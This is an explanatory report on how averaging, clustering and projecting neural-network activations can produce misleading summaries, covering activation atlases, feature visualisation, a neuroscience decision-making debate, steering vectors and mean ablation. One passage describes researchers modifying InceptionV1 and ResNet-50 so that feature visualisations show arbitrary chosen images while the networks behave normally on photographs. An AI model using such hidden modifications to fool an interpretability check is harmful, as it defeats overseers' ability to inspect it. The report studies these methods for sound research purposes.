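# When averaged, clustered or decomposed neural network activations show features that no single input produces

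## Activations, summaries of them, and when a summary misleads

Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. They often record a network's internal activity on thousands or millions of inputs, then summarise the recordings by averaging them, sorting them into groups or plotting them on a map. A summary can reveal a pattern that nobody could see in a single recording, but it can also contain patterns that the summarising created and that match nothing the network does with any one input.

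### Activations, directions and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for every possible next word. It does this through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and calculates another. The first layer works on the input, and each later layer works on the result of the one before, until the last layer gives the output. The list that a layer produces for one input is its activation for that input. *Cluster Paths* (2025), which introduces a way of explaining networks by grouping their activations, writes the activation of layer l for the input x as A^(l) = f^(l)(x), where f^(l) is the whole calculation up to and including that layer. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate activation for each token. Many image models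 have a separate activation for each patch of the picture.

Each number in the list is the output of one unit, or neuron. A list of two numbers marks a point on a plane, and a list of four thousand marks a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, where distances and angles work the same way. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across all the numbers. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. For example, the activation (3, 1) lies 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

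A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a dog's ear in a picture or a text being in French. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, recounts how early work looked for features in single neurons and ran into trouble because many neurons respond to several kinds of feature. Many researchers now look for features in directions instead, often on the hypothesis of superposition, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

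A single activation is a few thousand unlabelled numbers, which makes it nearly unreadable. The deeper reason for summarising is to find what many activations have in common. Sharkey and colleagues separate research into why a model made one particular decision from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how it solves a general class of problems. Mechanistic interpretability rests on the hypothesis that networks generalise because they reuse the same computation across many inputs. If a network uses the same computation on a thousand photographs of dogs, the thousand activations should share something, and an average should keep the shared part while the peculiarities of each photograph cancel out. If those peculiarities are independent, averaging a hundred activations shrinks them tenfold.

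This report refers to several kinds of summary. A mean averages each number across a set of activations. Clustering sorts activations into groups of similar ones. A centroid is the mean of a group, while a medoid is the actual member with the smallest average distance to the others. A projection replaces each activation with a shorter list of numbers, often two, so that the whole set can be plotted on a flat map. A dictionary is a learned list of directions, and a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. According to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), projections let people see the overall structure of a set of activations, and clustering gives a higher-level view of a model's behaviour across samples than explaining a single prediction can.

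### Two questions about a summary

That higher-level view describes a population of inputs. Researchers usually want to use it to draw conclusions about how the network handles each input, which requires a separate argument. *Cluster Paths* sorts each layer's activations into clusters and records the sequence of clusters each input passes through. It then explicitly hypothesizes that two inputs with the same sequence go through the same intermediate concepts and that the network treats them similarly. The clustering alone does not establish this, because two activations can be near each other and still fall on opposite sides of a threshold in the next layer.

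Before drawing conclusions about single inputs from a summary, it helps to check whether any single input produces an activation like the summary, and whether the network uses that activation in the way we would infer from the summary when processing a single input.

Often, no input produces an activation like the summary. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the mean of a set of activations "need not be anything the model ever produces", which is one reason its clustering method doesn't use running means. Two activations with thousands of entries will hardly ever match exactly, so "like" has to allow for some difference. A sensible limit is the distance between real activations of similar inputs.

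A summary can match a real activation and still describe something the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer produces three numbers and no later layer uses the third. A researcher who sorts activations by the third number may get two clean groups, each with a real activation as its medoid, but the grouping won't help explain how the network reaches its output. Sharkey and colleagues raise a related warning about probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept out of activations. A probe detects a correlation with the concept, and the network need not use what the probe found.

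An aggregation artifact is structure in a summary that matches neither the activation of any single input nor the way the network processes one. This definition excludes the grouping by a number the network doesn't read, which is a mistake about what the network uses and has nothing to do with aggregation. It also excludes a mean that no input produces but that still correctly predicts what the network does with each input.

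### An average that no input produces

A very small network shows how an artifact arises. Suppose a layer has two units, with outputs x1 and x2, and half of the inputs produce (1, 0) while the other half produce (0, 1). The mean activation is then (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces.

Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(0.75 − |x1 − x2|). ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An ordinary network can compute the absolute difference |x1 − x2| from two ReLUs, as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). On either real activation the difference is 1, so the unit outputs ReLU(−0.25), which is 0. On the mean the difference is 0, so the unit outputs 0.75. For comparison, the table includes a unit that computes only the sum x1 + x2.

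| Activation | x1 + x2 | ReLU(0.75 − \|x1 − x2\|) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), from half of the inputs | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), from the other half | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the mean | 1 | 0.75 |

The ReLU unit outputs zero on every input but responds strongly to their mean. A researcher who fed the mean into the rest of the network might therefore conclude that the unit detects whatever the inputs have in common. Measuring distances would do little to reveal the mistake, because the mean is closer to both real activations than they are to each other. It lies about 0.71 from each, while they lie about 1.41 apart.

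For a nonlinear function f, f(mean of x) need not equal the mean of f(x). Here f(mean of x) is 0.75 and the mean of f(x) is 0. For a linear function, such as the sum in the table, the two are always equal, even when no input produces the mean of x. Networks contain both kinds of calculation, so the same mean can give the correct average output for one unit but not for the unit next to it.

How much a mean misleads depends on how widely the activations spread. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever a ReLU switches on or off. If all the activations lie within one linear piece, their mean does too, and the output at the mean equals the mean of the outputs. For instance, if the inputs in the example had produced (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the mean would be (0.95, 0.05), and the later unit would give 0 on all three. For a smooth function f of one variable, the gap between the mean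 of f(x) and f(mean of x) is roughly half the second derivative of f times the variance of x, provided the spread is small. Averaging over near-identical inputs is therefore much less likely to mislead than averaging over a broad category.

The mean is still accurate as a description of the population. If we already know that the first unit is always either on or off, the mean establishes that it is on for half of the inputs. But the unit isn't at half strength on any single input. A different network that produced (0.5, 0.5) on every input would have the same mean, so the mean alone isn't enough to distinguish the two networks. In that second network, the later unit would give 0.75 every time.

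### Ramps or steps: a precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for years over a case of this same problem, with much more limited access to the data. Anyone who runs an artificial network can record every activation for every input. A living neuron fires brief electrical pulses, or spikes, at irregular times, and one trial of an experiment contains too few of them to show how the neuron's firing rate changes over time. Neuroscientists therefore usually repeat the trial many times and average the results.

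The dispute concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a brain area involved in planning eye movements. A monkey watches a patch of dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Averaged over trials, the firing rate of many LIP neurons climbs gradually before the monkey chooses the target that the neuron responds to, and climbs faster when the motion is stronger. Researchers widely interpreted this ramp as the accumulation of evidence. In the standard account, drift-diffusion, the evidence moves a running total steadily towards one option (the drift), while noise in the evidence makes the total wander (the diffusion). The animal decides when the total reaches a bound.

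The same ramp would appear if the neuron's firing rate jumped once per trial, at a different time on each. Suppose the rate jumps from 10 to 40 spikes per second, and the jumps are spread evenly between 200 and 700 milliseconds. By 450 milliseconds the rate has jumped on half of the trials, so the average is 25 spikes per second, a rate that occurs on no trial. The average rises in a straight line over the whole interval only because the proportion of trials on which the rate has jumped rises steadily.

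Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested whether ramping averages could come from sudden steps on individual trials. They fitted two statistical models to the individual trials of each of 40 LIP neurons whose average responses ramped. In one model the firing rate drifted noisily up to a bound, and in the other it jumped from an undecided level to one of two decided levels. The stepping model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons on a score that weighs fit against complexity, and the evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in six. Both models reproduced the average response fairly well, with the stepping model explaining 94 per cent of its variation and the ramping model 78 per cent. They differed more in predicting how much the responses varied between trials, where the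 stepping model explained 40 per cent and the ramping model did worse than a constant guess.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”*, rejected the conclusion. They argued that if the neurons stepped at the moment of decision, the firing rate on slow trials should stay neutral until the end, but it does not in experiments where the monkey answers when ready. If the neurons instead stepped at scattered times during deliberation, late evidence should affect firing less than early evidence, because more neurons would already have stepped. But in an experiment that replaced the dots with a sequence of shapes, each carrying a known amount of evidence, the effect did not diminish. They also thought the comparison was unfair because the stepping model allowed for variable timing, while the ramping model had a fixed start. The monkey probably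 gathered evidence for 300 milliseconds or less in trials of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and could have begun at any point.

The reply, *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* (2016), set these points aside as not relevant to the original finding that steps gave the better statistical description of most of the neurons. Part of the disagreement did depend on the choice of model. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, gave the ramping model a non-zero baseline and a more flexible link between the running total and the firing rate. The ramping model then accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model. For many of those neurons, the fitted ramps fluctuated so much that the distinction between ramp and step became unclear.

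Latimer and colleagues had written that telling whether the population ramps or jumps on a single trial would require recording many neurons at once. New probes made that possible. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded between 54 and 203 LIP neurons at a time in two monkeys, 1,084 neurons in all. The team, which included Shadlen, combined the neurons' activity at each moment into one weighted sum, which gave a usable trace for each trial without averaging over trials. The traces meandered and spread apart over time, and the correlations between earlier and later values closely followed the pattern that theory predicts for diffusion. Among trials with the same motion, the traces also helped predict which target the monkey would choose and how soon, whereas sums with randomly shuffled weights predicted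 almost nothing. Several methods of choosing the weights gave similar traces.

On this evidence, the smooth ramp is a real component of what happens on single trials, although no single trial looks like it. It fails the first of the two questions but does fairly well on the second, so it is not an aggregation artifact in the sense defined above. But the evidence on use is correlational, and the new traces are themselves sums over neurons, so the study shows much more about the population than about individual neurons. In their commentary *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) compare the population to a flock of birds that turns together while each bird follows its own path. They note that individual neurons could still behave differently from the population, but doubt that this would matter for the animal's behaviour.

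In related recordings, averaging hid a difference between two brain areas. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded from LIP and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps produce eye movements. Averaged over trials, the two areas looked much alike while the monkey was deciding. On single trials, LIP activity drifted, while the colliculus also fired in sudden bursts, some of them well before any eye movement. These early bursts occurred on about a tenth of trials and vanished from the average because their timing varied. The two areas also differed in function. When the researchers silenced part of the colliculus with a drug, the monkeys decided more slowly in favour of the affected target and chose it less often, as if they now needed more evidence for it.

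In the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, activity averaged over trials differs greatly from neuron to neuron. Many had taken this as a sign of complicated dynamics. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) modeled single trials and traced most of the variety to one shared process, to which each neuron responded in its own way.

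## Drawing averaged activations: activation atlases and synthetic images

Neuroscientists can plot an average firing rate against time, but an average activation has no equally obvious picture, so researchers have devised ways to draw it. The best known is the activation atlas, a map of small synthetic pictures, each representing the mean of many activations.

### From a million photographs to one map

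In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues (2019) drew atlases of InceptionV1, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "snorkel" or "frying pan". It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of a photograph.

To map one layer, the team ran a million randomly chosen training photographs through the network and kept one activation from each, at a random position away from the edges. They found that 100,000 activations were often enough. Each activation may contain 512 numbers. They laid out the activations on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar activations close together. Then they drew a grid over the plane, averaged the activations in each cell, and used an optimiser to produce an image for each average.

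In the atlas of a layer about halfway through the network, animal heads fill the top left. Further down, they give way to fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, sand and water. Pictures of text and people are on the other side, and round fruits are grouped together, sorted mostly by colour.

Each cell also has a class label. For every activation h in the cell, Carter and colleagues estimated its contribution to the network's score for class c as h · ∇score_c. The gradient ∇score_c lists how fast the score rises with each number in h, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, as when measuring an activation along a direction. They averaged these estimates over the cell and chose the class with the highest average as the label.

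The label therefore comes from real activations, each in the context of its own photograph. In terms of the earlier toy network, the label is a mean of f(x), while the picture is an attempt to draw the mean of x. But a label can be correct for the cell as a whole and still fit none of its members. Suppose one activation contributes 10 to "wolf", 8 to "fox" and 0 to "cat", and another contributes 10 to "cat", 8 to "fox" and 0 to "wolf". The average is highest for "fox", which is neither activation's top class. In early layers, Carter and colleagues found the top labels fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its context is weak evidence for any class.

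### How the optimiser draws an average

The optimiser starts from noise, runs it through the network as far as the chosen layer, and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise a score. The simplest score is the dot product h · v, where h is the activation that the image produces and v is the target, here the mean of a cell. Carter and colleagues multiplied it by a power of the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

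(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n = (h · v) × cos(h, v)^n

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and a larger n gives the angle more weight. If the target is (1, 0), an image that produces the activations (10, 10) has a dot product of 10. An image that produces (6, 0) has a dot product of only 6, although its activations point in exactly the target direction. With n = 2, the scores become 5 and 6, so the second image scores higher. To compare networks using atlases, *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) raised the angle term to the fourth power and kept it from falling below 0.1.

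Doubling the length of v doubles the score of every image, so the same image still scores highest. The picture therefore doesn't show the length of the mean, which we could use to detect disagreement: activations of similar length have a long mean if they point in similar directions and a short one if they don't. The score also keeps rising as h gets longer, so the finished image can activate the layer much more strongly than any photograph in the cell did.

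### How a cell can show something no photograph contains

A grid cell can contain more than one group of activations. Suppose a cell holds the two groups from the toy network, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the target is (0.5, 0.5). With n = 2, an image that produces (1, 0), as half of the photographs do, scores 0.25, while an image that produces (1, 1) scores 1. The optimiser will therefore favour an image with both properties, if it can find one, even though each photograph in the cell has only one.

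A cell can also contain activations that are far apart in the original 512-dimensional space, because UMAP preserves only some of that space's local structure. Their mean may then lie in a region that no activation occupies. Carter and colleagues give a similar warning about the paths that viewers can trace across an atlas, such as from water to beach to rocky cliffs, or from a single fruit to many. These paths are smooth on the plane, but the team did not know how they run through the original space.

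The optimiser always returns an image, whatever the target, and without constraints that image tends to be noise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the gradient, which determines how each pixel changes, often has large components at high spatial frequencies, whereas natural images consist mostly of low ones. The result is a fine-grained pattern that strongly activates the network but that people can't recognise. The usual remedy, which the atlas borrows from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random during optimisation, so that only patterns robust to these changes build up. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used the same remedy to draw concept vectors, directions that researchers fit to a concept such as "car" or "horse". Matching the direction alone often produced high-frequency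 artifacts, while the constrained version produced exaggerated features related to the concept.

A recognisable animal head in an atlas thus comes from both the target and the constraints, so its clarity is poor evidence that any real activation resembles the target. A useful control would be to average activations picked at random from the whole layer, draw those averages too, and see whether viewers find them any less convincing.

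### Choosing a method by the look of its pictures

Carter and colleagues acknowledged most of these problems. They compared the size of the grid cells to the width of the bars in a histogram. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and a bad one can hide important features in the averages. Using t-SNE, a similar algorithm, instead of UMAP could change the map, and so could changing the settings of either. An atlas can only show activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare.

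They also tried clustering the activations directly with k-means and other algorithms. They considered this safer in one respect, since cluster centres are by definition close to groups of activations that the network produces, and averages over grid cells need not be. (The centre of a broad cluster can still be some way from all of its members.) But they kept the grid because they judged the pictures from clustering "subjectively worse and less interpretable", and because a grid lets viewers zoom in without rearranging the map.

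The team also used the cosine term and whitened the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, because both steps seemed to improve the pictures. They wrote that they did not yet fully understand why.

This is reasonable for a tool meant to prompt ideas, but it weakens the pictures as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, the atlases worked better than expected and "seem to strongly suggest that neural network activations can be meaningful to humans". But if researchers try several ways of grouping and drawing activations and keep the one with the clearest pictures, we should expect clear pictures whether or not the activations are meaningful to humans.

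The failure of the cluster centres is more informative than the success of the grid. Averaging over neighbours in the layout may create tidy, typical-looking images that individual activations would not give. Alternatively, the clusters may have been too broad, or the algorithms may have suited the data badly. To help decide between these explanations, one could measure how far each cell's mean lies from the nearest real activation and check whether the clearest pictures come from the closest means.

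### Testing the atlas with image patches

The strongest evidence for the atlas comes from experiments on the network's behaviour. To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged activations by how much more they supported one class than the other. Among the activations that supported "great white shark" over "grey whale", they noticed a picture that resembled a baseball. They suspected that the network used one detector for both the red stitching of a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. Carter (2019) reports on Google's research blog that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and that a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

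Other comparisons suggested that adding noodles would change the model's answer from frying pan to wok, and that adding something round and metallic would change it from snorkeller to scuba diver. The team tested ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs each. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two of every five photographs, or one in two with the most effective size and the best of the four corners. OpenAI gives a success rate of 45 per cent for the noodles and up to 93 per cent for some other patches. The team also compared the patches with random noise to check that they were not just covering up evidence for the original class.

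These results are evidence about how the network handles single inputs. A baseball raised the score for sharks, which favours the explanation that baseballs and sharks' mouths share a feature in the network. If a cell looked like both only because the grid had combined two groups that the network keeps apart, there would be no particular reason for a baseball to raise that score.

But the patches were photographs of real objects, and each had its own activation. The researchers did not feed a cell's mean into the network or check that a patch's activation resembled that mean. A picture of a blend would have worked just as well if it had made them think of the right object. The success rates also apply only to hand-picked hypotheses about one network. Carter and colleagues stress that some comparisons suggest no such patch and that some pictures in the atlas have no effect when used in this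 way. The noise control also doesn't show how much the atlas contributed. Someone who had never seen an atlas might well guess that noodles suggest a wok, but would be unlikely to guess that a baseball suggests a shark.

### Neurons with several kinds of preferred image

Blending can occur even when the target is a single neuron. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied a variant of AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. Its "grocery store" neuron has to respond to rows of fruit and vegetables, to a scene with a cashier, and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Earlier methods searched for one image that excited such a neuron as much as possible, and often produced implausible mixtures of colours, scales and parts of objects, probably because different areas of the image came to resemble different kinds of photograph.

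Nguyen and colleagues first separated the different kinds of image within a class. They took the class's roughly 1,300 training photographs, computed their activations in a late layer, projected these to two dimensions and divided them into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest the centre and started the optimiser from that blurry mean instead of from noise. For the "bell pepper" neuron, this produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, several red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. The average is only a starting point, and the optimiser can move away from it.

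They also started the optimiser from blends of two photographs of different kinds, mixed in varying proportions. It usually produced one kind or the other, not a hybrid. Blends of a distant group of ostriches with a close-up of ostrich heads produced one or the other, but blends of a stuffed pepper and a cut one produced a whole pepper instead.

This suggests that blending is more likely in an atlas cell than in a neuron. A neuron that responds to either of two things can reach a high value with only one of them, so an optimiser can produce that one and miss the other. But when the target is the mean of two groups, an image that belongs to only one group matches it poorly, as the scores of 0.25 and 1 showed.

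Some blends may accurately show what a neuron responds to. A picture synthesized for one neuron in a hidden layer of AlexNet seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the neuron most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might respond to "something underwater". If so, the picture illustrates a real property, though oddly. Alternatively, their clustering may have failed to separate the kinds of photograph, in which case the method produced the combination. They tried two other techniques for tracing what had activated the neuron, but neither settled the question.

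### Do synthetic images help people predict a neuron's response?

If a synthetic image shows what a neuron responds to, people who see it should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that did the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs also excited it strongly. The reference images were sometimes synthetic, made with the 2017 method that the atlas uses, and sometimes ordinary photographs.

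The same group later made the task harder. Advocates of synthetic images had argued that these images isolate what causes a response, and can show, for example, whether a unit needs a dog's whole face or only its eye. In Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues' *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), 323 crowd workers saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit. A grey or coloured square hid a different part of each copy. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the unit's response most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. The workers had to choose the copy with the higher response.

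The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies. Guessing would give 50.

| Task | Synthetic references | Photographs as references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs (10 participants) | 82 | 92 | close to 50 |
| Same task, second experiment (23 participants) | 72 | 91 | – |
| Second experiment, with only one reference image | 64 | 73 | – |
| Choose between two hidden areas (crowd workers) | 67 | 67 | 60 |

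Synthetic images clearly carry some information, but photographs did better in the first task and equally well in the second. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people, or between randomly chosen units and units picked for having clear pictures. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as references because the participants were judging photographs, but the test has been defended as appropriate because researchers mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural inputs.

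In the task with hidden areas, always choosing the copy that left the main object visible gave 63 per cent accuracy without any reference images. Synthetic images added only about four points. The fixed size of the squares may have limited everyone's performance, since a square often can't cover exactly the part that matters.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were again more helpful references than synthetic images in every network, and people who saw them answered about 80 per cent correctly. For two of the networks, the researchers then replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs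 as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. People seem to learn little about a unit's more ordinary strong responses from seeing what activates it most.

### Does the network process synthetic images as it does photographs?

People may fail to understand an accurate picture, so it helps to test the network directly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, optimised images for the output units of InceptionV1, each of which stands for a known class. They ran the images through the network and correlated the activations at every layer with those of real photographs. They scaled the results so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes.

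The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, a synthetic cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas were. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that such images don't explain how networks process natural ones. They accepted that a good synthetic image might differ from photographs in simple textures, but thought it should at least match them in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

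The result applies most directly to images optimised for the final layer, because the optimiser can then use every layer of the network to reach its target in an unusual way. Atlas pictures have targets in earlier layers, so they might do better. The comparison also covers entire activations, including the part due to a photograph's background, so a picture of nothing but cat faces would lose some similarity even if the network processed the faces normally. But backgrounds alone seem unlikely to bring the similarity down to that of unrelated classes.

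A network can be deliberately altered so that a unit's synthetic image is unrelated to its normal behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from synthetic images, and used its output to switch between two behaviours. The altered units responded normally to photographs, but the optimiser produced whatever picture the researchers had chosen, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 yield nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. It worked because optimised images usually excite units far more than photographs do, so the researchers could add units that stayed inactive for every photograph. Nobody expects an ordinary network to contain such modifications.

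Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on the accuracy that can be guaranteed when predicting a unit's responses from its most and least exciting images. Let f(x) be the unit's response to an input x, and suppose we know where f is largest and smallest and its values there, f_max and f_min. Guessing the midpoint for every other input gives an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. For neural networks in general, no method using only this information can guarantee a smaller worst-case error. For example, suppose f is a function of one number that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It could stay near 0 until just before the end or jump almost to 1 at the start, with the same extremes, so the guess at x = 0.5 with the smallest worst-case error is one half. The theorem concerns only the worst case, and the human experiments show that real units are often more predictable than that.

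Researchers can check these pictures against what is already known from other sources. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) does this with a model that predicts human brain activity. It optimises a stimulus for each of seven regions, with the region's mean predicted response as the target. The stimulus for a face area suppressed a place area, and vice versa, as their known preferences would suggest. The stimuli for early visual areas were much less specific. The one optimised for area V2 drove the neighbouring area V1 slightly more than V1's own stimulus did (0.158 against 0.155), in keeping with the two areas' similar preferences. This overlap shows up only when each stimulus is also tested on regions other than its target.

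Another approach is to give the optimiser a more realistic target. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) fits the activations of the synthetic image to those of real photographs instead of making one response as large as possible. The method sorts the synthetic image's activations in each channel of a layer, does the same for reference photographs, and reduces the difference between the two sorted lists. It can also weight the activations by how much they contribute to the neuron under study, so that background grass, for example, doesn't appear in the picture of a neuron that responds to ears.

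They tested their pictures of ImageNet classes with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. For ResNet-50, CLIP recognised the class in 67 per cent of their pictures and 69 per cent of real photographs, but in only 7 per cent of pictures made with the 2017 method. ResNet-50 itself assigned only 21 per cent of those older pictures to the intended class. In a two-dimensional map of five dog breeds, the older pictures all landed on a single point away from every photograph, while the new ones fell in the middle of the correct clusters. The 58 participants in a study also found the new pictures easier to understand.

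The positions on the map partly follow from the method, which fits the pictures to activations of photographs. The results from CLIP and from the participants are more independent of the method. Görgün and colleagues criticise rival methods that rely on image generators, because nobody can tell which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. Their own use of reference photographs raises a milder form of the same doubt. When there are several references, the method averages their sorted activations to get its target, so a set with two kinds of photograph could still give a target that fits neither.

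## Average vectors put back into a model: steering and mean ablation

Researchers insert average activations into a running model to change its behaviour (steering) or to find out what one of its components contributes (mean ablation). Unlike visualising an average, this changes what the model computes, because later layers work with the average or with something derived from it. An average that no input produces can therefore cause computations that no input would.

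### Making and inserting the averages

In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. To make a difference-in-means steering vector, researchers record this vector on n prompts that show some behaviour (a⁺) and n that don't (a⁻), and subtract one mean from the other:

v = (1/n) Σ aᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ aᵢ⁻

They then add λv to the residual stream while the model handles a new prompt. The multiplier λ sets the strength.

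In a popular version, contrastive activation addition, the prompts come in pairs that ask the same question and differ only in the answer at the end. The vector is the mean of the differences dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻. Subtracting removes what the two prompts in a pair have in common, such as the topic. Averaging then keeps mainly what the differences have in common. If the desired answer is (A) in half of the pairs and (B) in the other half, the difference between the letters cancels out. What remains may not be the intended behaviour, and averaging can even remove that behaviour. If half of the pairs differ by (1, 0) and the other half by (−1, 0.2), the mean difference is (0, 0.1), which resembles neither.

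Mean ablation replaces the output A(x) of a component, such as a neuron or an attention head, with its mean over many inputs, Ā = (1/n) Σ A(xⱼ). If L(x, a) is the model's error on input x when the component outputs a, the component's importance is the average increase in error, L(x, Ā) − L(x, A(x)). Mean ablation keeps the part of the output that is the same for every input and removes the part that varies. A component with a constant output therefore has an importance of zero, even if the model would fail without it.

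### One average, many different effects

Suppose that adding a vector raises a model's score for the desired answer by 3 on 60 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 40 per cent. The average effect is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = +1, but no prompt shows a change of +1. A vector that raised the score by 1 on every prompt would have the same average effect but would be far more reliable.

Early studies of steering mostly reported averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on individual prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most about a model's personality and behaviour. They made each vector from 40 per cent of a dataset and tested it on another 50 per cent. For each prompt, they took the model's raw score for the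 desired answer minus its raw score for the other answer, at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the prompt's steerability.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset. On some prompts it was negative, meaning the vector had the opposite of the intended effect, and in several datasets this happened on almost half of the prompts. Some datasets had two separate clusters of prompts, much as in the example above. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was (A) or (B), or Yes or No. Tan and colleagues had balanced these options so that they cancelled out of the vector, but the vector's effect on each prompt still depended on them.

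Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama 2 with 36 datasets, using 250 training and 500 test questions from each. Steering moved the scores the wrong way on about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Such a shift makes the desired answer less likely but doesn't always change the model's answer. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which reports the experiments more fully, shows that even on the six datasets where steering worked best, scores moved the wrong way on between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of prompts.

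The team also made vectors from seven prompt formats, some with added instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had similar average effects but often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The formats tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, but their agreement across individual prompts was much weaker and sometimes negative, so two vectors with the same average effect could work on different prompts.

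### What predicts success

Braun and colleagues measured how closely the individual differences dᵢ in a dataset aligned with their mean v by averaging the cosine similarity between each dᵢ and v. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer prompts in the wrong direction on datasets where this average was higher. An average slightly above zero doesn't indicate agreement, because each difference contributes to the mean. If 250 differences of equal length were all at right angles to one another, each would still have a cosine similarity of 1/√250, or about 0.06, with their mean.

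More data would probably not improve the weak vectors, because an average can be very stable and still represent its members badly. For most of the 36 datasets, a vector made from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the search for predictors of steerability to six newer models and 38 datasets. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. In synthetic data with a known true direction, the ratio was high mainly when v pointed along that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). This suggests that steering fails when other features contaminate the mean, though Bhattarai and Alhanai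 note that some third factor could explain both results. They measured steerability from the average score over test prompts, so a high ratio predicts a strong average effect but not necessarily a uniform one.

In Braun's thesis, the two groups of activations from a dataset that was hard to steer overlapped along v but separated completely along a direction fitted to tell them apart. This is weak evidence that the model represents even the hard behaviours clearly, because Braun fitted and checked the direction on the same 1,000 activations. In Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points into two groups, even if we assign them to the groups at random. Checking the direction on held-out activations would be a fairer test.

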